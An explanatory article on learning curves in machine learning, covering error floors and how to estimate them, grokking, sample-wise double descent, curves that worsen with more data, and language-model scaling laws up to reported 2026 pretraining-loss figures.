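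e_new = k·(e_pre)^α + e_floor

e_floor is the error that would remain if the network made no mistakes on its pretraining task. The horizontal axis is pretraining accuracy, not the number of examples, but controlled experiments connect the two. The team raised the share of JFT used for pretraining from 2% to 100%, and separately varied the network's size and the number of passes over the data. All three changes moved the results along the same curve.

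For the same new task, e_floor changed significantly with the pretraining collection and with the number of labelled examples. The task's Bayes error depends on neither, so e_floor is not simply the Bayes error, and at least part of it must be removable.

Some tasks levelled off sooner because their best features came from lower layers of the network. For tasks close to the pretraining task, the last layers gave the best features. For images of bowel tissue, which levelled off early, layers 5 and 6 did better than the last, so improving the upper layers through further pretraining helped little. The best settings also differed between tasks. Stronger weight decay on the final layer lowered pretraining accuracy but raised accuracy on several new tasks, by different amounts. More labelled examples of the new task, pretraining data that resemble it more closely, or settings chosen for it lower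 the error floor.

The exact height of the floor is extrapolated, because no network reached zero pretraining error. But several tasks had visibly stopped improving within the measured range. The formula also predicted held-out networks well, and its errors were about ten times smaller when the team fitted it only to the best networks at each level of pretraining accuracy.

### Floor or shallow slope

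A curve approaching a floor and a curve with a shallow exponent can look alike over the training-set sizes researchers can measure. The invented ten-class curve, 0.05 + 4·n^(−0.4), shows the difference.

| Training examples | Error | Fall since the row above | Slope since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.302 | | |
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.152 | −0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.090 | 0.060 | −0.22 |
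| 1,000,000 | 0.066 | 0.024 | −0.14 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.07 |

The exponent is −0.4 throughout, but the curve's slope on log-log axes is always shallower than that. Someone who measured error only at 100,000 and one million examples would find a slope of −0.14, close to the −0.128 that the Baidu team reported for translation, and might mistake the curve for an ordinary shallow power law.

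Even with a third measurement between those two, the bend would be easy to miss. At 316,000 examples, the true curve is only 0.18 percentage points below the straight line, and with 10,000 test examples the standard error of each measured error rate is about 0.26 points. Using the same test examples at every size cancels only some of this noise.

The third column gives a better test. The floor is the same in every row, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from another. Each fall is 0.4 times the one before, which is 10^(−0.4), and this recovers the true exponent. If the exponent from the falls is clearly steeper than the slope, the curve has a floor. If the two agree, any floor is too low to matter at those sizes. Three errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, at sizes that grow by a constant factor, also give the floor directly:

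c = (e₁·e₃ − e₂²)/(e₁ + e₃ − 2·e₂)

The first three rows give 0.05, as they should, but the estimate is unreliable when the sizes are close together. If the third error is off by up to 0.3 percentage points in either direction, the estimated floor ranges from 0.041 to 0.058 for sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. For sizes of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, it ranges from −0.014 to 0.093, which is too wide to be useful.

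### A procedure for finding the floor

1. Train at five or more sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor, over at least a hundredfold range.
2. At the small sizes, train several networks with different random seeds on different random subsets.
3. Fit the formula with its floor, giving noisy measurements less weight.
4. Plot training error beside test error.
5. At the largest size, train a clearly larger model as well.
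6. Leave the largest size out of the fit, forecast its error, and compare the forecast with the measurement.

Hoiem and colleagues worked out the weights for the third step. They assumed that the variance between runs has a small constant part, from the random start of training, and a part that shrinks as 1/n, from random sampling of the data. Each measurement's weight is one divided by the product of this variance and the number of runs at that size, so a size with many runs does not dominate the fit. In their leave-one-size-out tests, the weighted fits missed by 1.04 percentage points on average, against 1.21 for unweighted fits and 1.42 for fits with a fixed exponent. Even with weighting, the fitted floor is unstable and worth reporting as a range. Ding similarly reports the spread of the exponent, fitting each repetition separately and dividing the standard deviation of the exponents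 by their mean.

The fourth and fifth steps distinguish an error floor set by the data from a model that is too small. If training and test error have nearly met and the larger model does no better, the data probably set the limit. If training error is still zero, testing a larger model is the only check. Small experiments can then narrow down the cause.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that points to it |
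| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing input information | Several people label the same inputs, or the model gets an extra input | People disagree, or the error falls with no extra rows |
| Wrong test labels | Experts recheck a random sample of the test set | Many labels change |
| Systematic errors in training labels | Experts relabel part of the training set | The model improves more than extra rows would explain |
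| Training data unlike the data in use | Measure error on held-out examples from both sources | The error is much lower on the training source |

For the second row, rechecking only the examples where the model's prediction differs from the label would miss every wrong label that the model also predicts. EVA-02 predicts many of ImageNet's wrong labels.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Hoiem and colleagues' forecast for 400 images per class was off by less than a percentage point, but it only doubled the data. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*, extrapolated further to choose the best network without training every candidate on all the data. Some forecast is needed because the ranking of networks can change with more data. On their plant photographs, DenseNet169 was the most accurate of 14 networks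 after training on 1,800 images but only fifth after training on 90,000. ResNet101 rose from third to first.

They fitted a power law without a floor to measurements at 1% and at 4% to 14% of the data, then trained the most promising candidates in full. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, the network that the fits ranked first made roughly 1.4 times as many mistakes as the best one. Choosing the network that performed best on a single subset worked better, at less than 1.2 times. When they trained the top five candidates in full, the fits to 1% and 14% of the data did better than the single subset. On ImageNet the two approaches hardly differed. Spacing the sizes widely helped, but using four sizes instead of two did not.

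Didyk and colleagues also found that repeating runs on the subsets helped less than training more of the top candidates in full. That advice suits choosing a network, but locating a floor requires repeated runs and more than two dataset sizes, because the formula has three constants. Part of their study used simulated curves that follow a power law down to the floor and then turn flat at a sharp corner. The three-constant formula bends much earlier, and its total error is still twice the floor where its power-law term alone equals the floor. Straight-line forecasts therefore look better on the simulated curves than they would on a curve that bends gradually.

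Forecasting no improvement is sometimes safest. *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model* (Nguyen, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, compared 16 formulas on learning curves from 20 classical methods and 246 datasets. Each formula was tested on predicting error at larger training sizes than it was fitted to. A power law with four constants had the best average rank, but repeating the last measured value gave the lowest average error, 0.204 on curves rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The four-constant power law averaged 0.259 and the three-constant one 0.305, because a few very bad fits outweighed many good ones. None of the methods was a large neural network, and many of the curves were already flat, which favours the last value. Repeating the last value is still a useful baseline for any forecast.

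*LCDB 1.1* (2025) also reports that formulas with four constants appear to work best for interpolating between measured sizes. In the power law, the fourth constant shifts n, which lets the curve bend at the smallest sizes. Deep-learning studies usually measure error at far fewer sizes than *LCDB 1.1* does, so they can rarely estimate a fourth constant.

Forecasts of language-model performance have been accurate when extrapolated modestly beyond the fitted range. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error below three percentage points on benchmark accuracy for held-out models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. The fit excluded models within five points of chance accuracy because their results were too noisy. The forecasts were based on compute rather than data, so they do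 not show how well such methods can estimate the lower limit that data set on error.

Forecast errors grow with the logarithm of how far the learning curve is extrapolated, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* illustrates with simulated pilot runs. If the estimated exponent is off by 0.05, the forecast of the reducible error is off by 41% after a thousandfold increase in data. Uncertainty about the lower limit on error adds to this.

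## Learning curves that jump, peak or get worse with more data

Under the three-constant formula, error always falls as data is added, and each example lowers it by less than the one before. On some measured curves, error instead stays near the guess level and then drops almost to zero, rises to a peak before falling again, or ends higher than it was with less data. A mismatch between training and test data can cause a late rise, as it did on the flight and weather tables. The curves in this section depart from the formula even when both sets come from the same source.

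### Jumps on arithmetic tasks

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. One table held division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could not use the meaning of the digits. The team trained it on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

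Trained on half of the division table, the network answered those equations almost perfectly within 1,000 updates, while its accuracy on the other half was still about 1%, the level of guessing. That accuracy barely improved before 100,000 updates, and the network needed almost a million to get nearly all of the equations right. The team named this delay grokking.

Grokking is a feature of the training curve, but it also affects the learning curve. On a table of 14,400 products of permutations, the network eventually reached 100% accuracy across a range of training-set sizes, and only the training time differed. When it trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed increased the median time by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make training take five to eight times as long. If researchers stop every run after the same number of updates, the learning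 curve stays near chance until the training set is large enough for the network to learn within that limit, and then it jumps.

The training-set size at which the jump occurs depends on the task and the training method. Training with weight decay took less than half as much data as training with most of the other changes the team tried. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar operations where order matters. The network never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within 100,000 updates, even when trained on 95% of the table.

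### Why memorising becomes more expensive

A training run of fixed length cannot show whether the network would eventually have learned the rule. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued that below a critical dataset size the network would not learn it, however long training lasted.

In their explanation, training keeps raising a network's scores even after it answers every training example correctly, which makes it more confident. Larger scores require larger parameters, but weight decay holds the parameters down. If the network can fit the training set with either a general rule or a lookup table of memorised answers, training favours whichever produces larger scores from parameters of the same total size.

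The general rule already gives the right answer to any equation that researchers add, so the parameter size it needs to produce given scores does not depend on the amount of data. The lookup table has to store each new equation, so it needs larger and larger parameters to produce the same scores. It needs smaller parameters than the rule on a tiny training set, the same size at the critical dataset size, and larger ones beyond that. Grokking occurs above the critical size because the network learns the lookup table quickly and the rule slowly, then gradually shifts its parameters from the lookup table to the rule.

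Varma and colleagues tested the explanation on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 equations. They trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise. The more equations such a network memorised, the larger the parameters it needed for a given score. Networks that had learned only the general rule needed parameters of the same size regardless of the amount of data.

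The explanation also implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. The team trained a network on the full table until it answered everything correctly, then continued training on only a small part of the table. When that part was well below the critical size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, although the network had seen no new or contradictory equations. As the team had predicted, the drop was sharp and came at the same size for every strength of weight decay. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both solutions but does not change which has the smaller penalty. Power and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the data needed, but they compared it with no decay under a fixed amount of training.

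Near the critical size, the two solutions can coexist. Among 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 equations, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, and one published example levelled off at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes over the data before they generalised fully.

The explanation relies on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient solutions in a similar way, but they did not test this.

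### Training below the threshold

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found a way for a network to generalise from fewer examples than training from scratch requires. They first trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the equations for addition and subtraction modulo 113, until it had learned the rule. They then trained a new network on the same operations modulo 107, using both the correct answers and the output probabilities of the first network (the teacher), a technique called distillation.

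Without a teacher, the new network did not generalise from 25% of the equations or less. At 20% it still failed after 30,000 iterations, twice the usual training time. With the teacher, it generalised from the same 20%, even without weight decay. The critical size is therefore a limit on learning from labelled examples alone. The teacher's outputs contain information about how the operation works that the network would otherwise have to learn from the equations.

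The 25% figure does not hold generally. Varma and colleagues trained on only 12% to 16% of their table, and many of their runs generalised after very long training. The training budget usually sets the threshold that researchers observe, which is higher than the dataset size at which the two solutions are equally efficient.

Singh and colleagues also argue that their results refute explanations based on weight decay, because the total size of the parameters kept growing while the network generalised. The evidence is mixed, since a network trained on 30% of the data without a teacher generalised within 15,000 iterations only with weight decay. Distillation removed the need for weight decay in these experiments, but weight decay may still play a part in ordinary training.

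### Smoother transitions on text

The transition is unusually sharp in arithmetic because one rule gives every answer. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for the same effect in classifying IMDB film reviews and Yelp customer reviews. To make a one-layer transformer grok on reviews, they multiplied its starting parameters by ten and used weak weight decay.

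On the film reviews, a network that had memorised its training set stayed at chance accuracy (50%) for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. The learning curve was much smoother, with accuracy rising from about 67% below the critical size to about 80% as the training set grew. On Yelp, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5%.

Varma and colleagues expect this difference. Predicting text takes many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and a model learns each at its own speed and with its own efficiency. If each skill had its own critical size, the many small drops in error could add up to a smooth power law, as they do for rare cases.

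### When more data slow learning down

Above the critical size, more data usually shortens the delay before a network generalises. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found an exception. They trained small transformers to take two five-letter strings and produce the 6-by-6 table of scores that biologists use to align DNA sequences. An answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right. As the training set grew from 200 examples toward 100,000, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy on new examples first fell and then rose. They found no such slowdown when the task was multiplying three-digit numbers.

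One contributing cause is the effort of fitting individual examples. The team added to each answer four random bits that a network could only memorise. On larger training sets, networks learned the score tables well before the random bits, and the bits took longer to learn as the number of examples grew.

The other proposed cause is that small samples contain accidental hints. The team studied this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The uncertainty about a cell's next value is at most one bit. The table shows how much of it a perfect predictor could remove by looking at a limited number of the three inputs.

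| Rule | No inputs | One input | Two inputs | Effect of more data on learning speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.75 | Faster, then constant |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Faster, then slower |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rarely generalises within the budget |

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Knowing one neighbour alone gives no information about the result, so the network has no easy first step in learning the rule. In a small random sample, however, one neighbour will correlate slightly with the result by chance. These correlations help the network start learning, and they weaken as the sample grows.

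Two experiments support this. When the team trained networks on rows with unusually many ones, which creates such hints, the networks learned rule 90 in far fewer updates at large sizes, even though the test rows were ordinary. When the team removed the one-neighbour hints from the first step of 2,000 training examples, networks took longer on average to fit them. The team did not measure comparable hints in the alignment task, so the explanation for that task remains a conjecture.

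This slowdown occurs over training time, so it would appear on a learning curve only if every run had the same limited number of updates. Longer training should remove it, but the peaks described next can occur even when training runs to completion.

### A peak in linear regression

The simplest model whose error rises with more data is linear regression. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considered a target that is a weighted sum of d random inputs plus noise. The model has to learn the d weights. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and runs until it converges. If β is the list of true weights and σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error above the noise level is approximately

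error(n) = (1 − n/d)·|β|² + σ²·n/(d − n), if n is less than d

error(n) = σ²·d/(n − d), if n is greater than d

The term (1 − n/d)·|β|² comes from the part of the rule that the examples have not yet determined. It falls steadily to zero at n = d. The other two terms come from fitting the noise, and they grow without limit as n approaches d from either side.

The table applies the formulas to Nakkiran's values of 1,000 inputs, a noise variance of 0.01 and weights with |β|² = 1. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, which is the guess level. The last column uses the standard formula for the same regression with the best weight decay strength.

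| Examples | Unrevealed part | Noise part | Total error | Total with the best weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without weight decay, the error falls until 900 examples, then rises, and does not come back down to that level until about 1,053 examples. Between 990 and 1,010 examples, the model does worse than guessing.

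The peak occurs because the model can only just fit all its examples at that point. With far fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent finds the smallest. With exactly 1,000 examples, only one set fits, and it has to reproduce the noise as well as the rule. Near this point, earlier examples already cover most of the directions in each new one. After 999 examples, the uncovered part of the next one has a length of about 1, against about 32 for the whole example. The model can correct its mistake on that example only by changing its weights along this short part, so a small amount of noise requires a large change. After 500 examples, the uncovered part has a length of about 22, and the same mistake requires a change 22 times smaller. Beyond 1,000 examples, the model can no longer fit every example, and the noise begins to average out.

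The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, which for linear regression is where the number of training examples n equals the number of input dimensions d. Researchers call this pattern sample-wise double descent because, as n grows, the error falls, rises to the peak and then falls again.

### How weight decay removes the peak

Weight decay penalizes the large weights that occur at the peak. Let s be the strength of the data along some direction, which is close to zero if the examples barely cover that direction. Plain regression multiplies the noise in that direction by 1/s, while weight decay of strength λ multiplies it by s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). The best λ in the table's example is 10, so the factor is at most 0.16. Without weight decay, the factor is typically several dozen in the weakest direction at n = d.

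A drawback is that weight decay also shrinks the part of the rule that lies in the weak directions. This does little harm, because the examples contain little information about those directions. Theorists have proved that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, as here, the error never rises with more data if the decay strength is optimal. With much weaker decay, the error still peaks, but at a lower level than without decay.

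### Peaks in deep networks

A deep network usually has far more parameters than inputs, and the amount of data at which its loss peaks depends on the network's size. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. The larger set generally gave a lower loss, but it also moved the peak to larger networks, because fitting more sentences takes a larger network. Some networks of intermediate size were well past the peak for 4,000 sentences but at the peak for 18,000, so they did worse with 4.5 times as much data.

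The same shift explains the plateau of the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a range of network sizes, training on four times as many photographs did not improve the test error, though much smaller and much larger networks did benefit from more data. A few networks peaked even with clean labels, but wrong training labels made peaks more pronounced, and randomising some labels could produce a peak in a network that had only a plateau with clean ones.

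The team's explanation resembles the one for linear regression. A network that can barely fit its data has in effect only one way to do so, and even slightly wrong labels distort everything it has learned. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, so it can fit the wrong labels with less distortion. Averaging several networks helped most near the threshold, which is consistent with this explanation because the distortion differs between networks and averaging reduces it.

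Early stopping usually removes the peak, because the network never reaches a perfect fit. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt a network when training stopped at the best moment, although they knew of no reason why it could not happen. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, they found a peak as network size increased, even with early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that practices such as early stopping may explain why scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no double descent.

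Regularisation does not remove every peak. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) showed that a single network can have one peak where the number of examples equals the number of inputs and another where it roughly equals the number of parameters. They trained a small network with 196 inputs to imitate another network's noisy outputs. Weight decay or averaging suppressed the peak at the number of parameters, which exists even without noise. Neither had much effect on the peak at the number of inputs, which came only from the noise. That peak was noticeable only when the noise was stronger than the signal, because the network's nonlinearity dampens it. It should therefore be too small to matter on most practical problems with reasonably clean labels.

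### Error that rises and stays up

A peak in error disappears with enough data. In another pattern, called dipping, error reaches its lowest point early, then rises and never gets that low again. This can happen when a method accurately estimates a quantity that is a poor guide to the right answer.

The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each item to the class whose average is closest, can get worse with more data. In an invented example, every item has one score. All items in class B score 0, while 90% of items in class A score −1 and the rest score 20. The true average of class A is 1.1, which is on the wrong side of B for the items that score −1. With unlimited data, the classifier misclassifies all of those items.

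| Examples from class A | Test error with equally common classes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 45% |

A small sample often contains no item that scores 20, so its average is −1. That is a bad estimate of the true mean, 1.1, but it works well for classification. More data improve the estimate but worsen the predictions. Weight decay would not help, because the method does not suit the data. A classifier that can draw two boundaries would separate the classes perfectly.

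### How often real curves misbehave

Peaks are easy to miss, so a survey of irregular learning curves needs closely spaced training-set sizes. On the linear-regression curve, a researcher who measured only at 800 and 1,600 examples would see the error fall from 0.24 to 0.017 and have no reason to suspect a peak in between.

*LCDB 1.1* is a database of learning curves for classifiers trained on tabular data. Its training sets start at 16 rows and grow by about 9% at a time, which samples the curves four times as densely as LCDB 1.0 did. The team trained each method 25 times at each size, using different random splits of the data. The main analysis covers 72 datasets that curators had selected partly to exclude very easy ones.

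The team tested for a rise by finding the largest increase in average error between any two training-set sizes on a curve and checking whether it was statistically significant. Searching many pairs will turn up large increases by chance, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so an increase counted only if chance would produce it less than about once in 25,000 times. They used a similar test for bulges, where the curve lies above the straight line between two of its points. A peak required a significant bulge with a significant rise before it and a significant fall after it. A dip was a significant rise that lasted to the largest size measured.

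The table gives the share of curves with each shape. Min–max scaling rescales every input to the same range, and standardising gives every input the same mean and spread. The last column comes from running the new tests on the older database.

| | No scaling | Min–max | Standardised | LCDB 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises somewhere | 9.9% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| Bulges somewhere | 11.5% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 5.7% |
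| Rises or bulges | 14.9% | 13.5% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Peak | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Dip | 6.1% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 4.6% |

The 14.9% is almost twice the 8.1% from the older data. The LCDB 1.0 paper concluded that the large majority of curves behave well, but it compared only neighbouring sizes, where increases are small, and measured fewer sizes. The denser grid probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the new database also has other datasets and includes four recent methods in its unscaled column.

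A flagged curve can still fit the three-region sketch. A curve that stays at the guess level and then starts to fall lies above the straight line between its ends, so the small-data region can be flagged as a bulge. The shares of rises, peaks and dips are better measures of how often more data hurt. The 5.0% for peaks is no higher than the tests' worst-case rate of false alarms. The true rate is probably much lower, because the correction is strict. A slightly less strict correction raised the total from 14.9% to 19%.

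The differences between methods were much larger than those between ways of scaling. The next table covers all 265 datasets in the database, without scaling.

| Method | Curves that rise or bulge |
| --- | --- |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1.5% |
| TabPFN v2 (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 1.5% |
| RealMLP (neural network with carefully chosen defaults) | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier (linear, with weight decay) | 17.0% |
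| Basic neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 74.3% |

The last two methods and linear discriminant analysis account for roughly 40% of the flagged curves. Linear discriminant analysis peaks where the number of rows is about the number of inputs, as linear regression does, and scaling makes no difference. The sigmoid support vector machine mostly dips. Nearest centroid dipped on some of the real datasets, which earlier work had shown only on artificial ones.

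The basic neural network had sudden drops in error, and some of its peaks came from an interaction between the batch size and the number of rows. Standardising the inputs largely fixed both problems, while min–max scaling did not always help. Most of TabNet's curves jumped. TabNet performed well at the largest sizes, so the team suspects that the model's default settings suit large tables and fail on small ones. If so, its jumps are more like the accuracy cliffs of badly tuned image networks than like grokking.

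RealMLP and TabPFN v2 have an advantage in this comparison because their developers used some of the same datasets when designing them. TabPFN v2 also ran only on the 210 datasets small enough for it. Even so, their low rates of badly behaved curves show that neural networks do not inherently produce such curves on small tables.

Irregular curves are harder to forecast. When the team fitted a four-constant power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large on curves that rise somewhere as on curves that only fall. Crossing curves also make it harder to choose a method by training all the candidates on a little data, dropping the worst and repeating with more. This common procedure nearly always found the best or second-best method in a group whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often in a group whose curves often cross.

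The database provides little evidence about large neural networks because it contains mostly small tables and every method ran with its default settings. The team did not test whether tuning removes the irregular shapes, partly because computing the existing curves had already taken 800,000 hours of processor time. Some dips might turn into peaks if the tables had more rows. Studies of large networks usually tune the settings, which should remove many peaks, but their measurements are widely spaced and could miss a narrow one.

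## Which regions appear in language-model pretraining

Large language models train on more examples than any other systems. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads billions or trillions of tokens of text and code and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. Pretraining learning curves plot next-token loss against the number of training tokens.

### Power laws with and without a floor

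In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in whichever resource was the bottleneck, with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for tokens and −0.050 for computation. Doubling the tokens therefore cut the loss by 6.4% when tokens were the bottleneck. The formulas did not include a minimum loss. The team knew that the loss must eventually level off, because text is not perfectly predictable, but saw no sign of this in its measurements.

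Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added the floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens, and fitted

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the same sum of a model term, a data term and a floor to images and small text collections in 2019.

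Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Their new constants fit the points better than the original ones, which fit poorly. The lower half of the table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built on its findings and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Losses are in nats per token.

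| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla's model term | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chinchilla's data term | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Share of that loss above the floor | 13% | 8% |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss but differ in how much of it could be removed by training on more text. For the computation used to train Chinchilla, the 2022 constants put the optimal amount of text at about 90 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants put it at about 18, close to the 20 that DeepMind chose using its other two methods.

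Most of the difference between the 2020 exponent of −0.095 and the much steeper −0.28 and −0.37 comes from the floor. For a very large model, the DeepMind formula has a slope on log-log axes of −0.12 at one billion training tokens and −0.065 at 23 billion, and a straight line between those two points has a slope of −0.09. The OpenAI team therefore probably fitted a straight line to a gently bending curve, since a shallow slope and a floor are hard to tell apart over a limited range. The match is only approximate because the two teams used different text.

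Developers now often choose to train far past the balance that minimises training compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained by DeepMind's standard, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. By the 2022 formula, training Chinchilla on 100 times as much text would shrink the data term of its loss from 0.16 to 0.04 and leave the model term at 0.08. Such a model would be approaching the plateau of a network of fixed size.

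### Why pretraining rarely meets the small-data region

A model that assigns equal probability to every token in DeepMind's 32,000-token vocabulary has a loss of 10.4 nats. The 2022 formula, extrapolated to smaller datasets, gives that loss at about one million tokens of training text, the length of seven or eight novels, and the refit gives it at about three million. DeepMind's smallest run used thousands of times as much text, and Chinchilla used a million times as much.

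Nobody fitted the formula to datasets near a million tokens, and the small-data region must end below that size. A model beats guessing once it has learned which words are common, which takes a few thousand words. The Baidu word models showed no plateau at the guess level even on their smallest subset, which had about a million words.

Another reason overfitting is rare in pretraining is that a model has little chance to lower its training loss by memorising when it sees each passage only once. But parts of the task can still be in the small-data region while the average loss falls smoothly. The rare-case account applies to a language with a few hundred surviving pages, or a fact that appears in one document, and a model may do little better than guess on such cases even after training on trillions of tokens.

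### What repeated text is worth

A developer with no fresh text left can train on the old text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of doing so in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They kept the DeepMind formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data. If U is the number of unique tokens and P the number of passes over them, it is

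D_eff = U·[1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−(P−1)/15.4))]

The first pass counts in full, and each later pass counts for less than the one before.

| Passes | Worth in fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 × the collection |
| 4 | 3.7 × |
| 16 | 10.6 × |
| 50 | 15.8 × |
| Unlimited | 16.4 × |

Up to about four passes, repeated text did nearly as well as new text. Repetition can at most have the effect of multiplying the data by 16.4, which cuts the data term by 54% when β is 0.28. The loss then stops falling because of the limited number of unique tokens, rather than the model's size or the unpredictability of language. On a learning curve plotted against unique tokens, the developer is stuck at a point where the curve still slopes downward.

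The constant 15.4 comes from one training recipe. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, larger models and ensembles to get results that would otherwise have taken about five times as much text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, stronger weight decay removed most of the damage from repeating text. Both studies used at most a few hundred million unique tokens, so it is uncertain how much of these gains would remain at the scale of a commercial model.

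Repetition also limits how strictly a developer can filter. Keeping only the best tenth of a collection means ten passes instead of one for the same amount of training. Patel and Han cite evidence that training for dozens of passes on strictly filtered text gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They think careful filtering helps small models most because those models have little capacity to spare. Synthetic text, which another model writes, might make up for the shortage, but Patel and Han did not test it.

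### The loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026

Companies seldom publish the pretraining loss of their commercial models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and gave OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5, all for the same held-out set from the company's codebase.

The measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for the cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

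The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. The last column is a combined score over many benchmarks, which Anthropic calculated with its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.7 | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 2.5 | |
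| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 2.5 | 127 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 2.5 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | 0.876 | 2.4 | 137 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | 2.5 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 2.1 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.1 | |

The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training stages, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. For example, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on benchmarks with practically the same loss. In 2026, the loss fell by more than it had in all the previous years since GPT-3.5.

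METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain plotted the 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Its loss is lower than Astra's by about as much as the new rate would produce in two months. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is about four to ten times.

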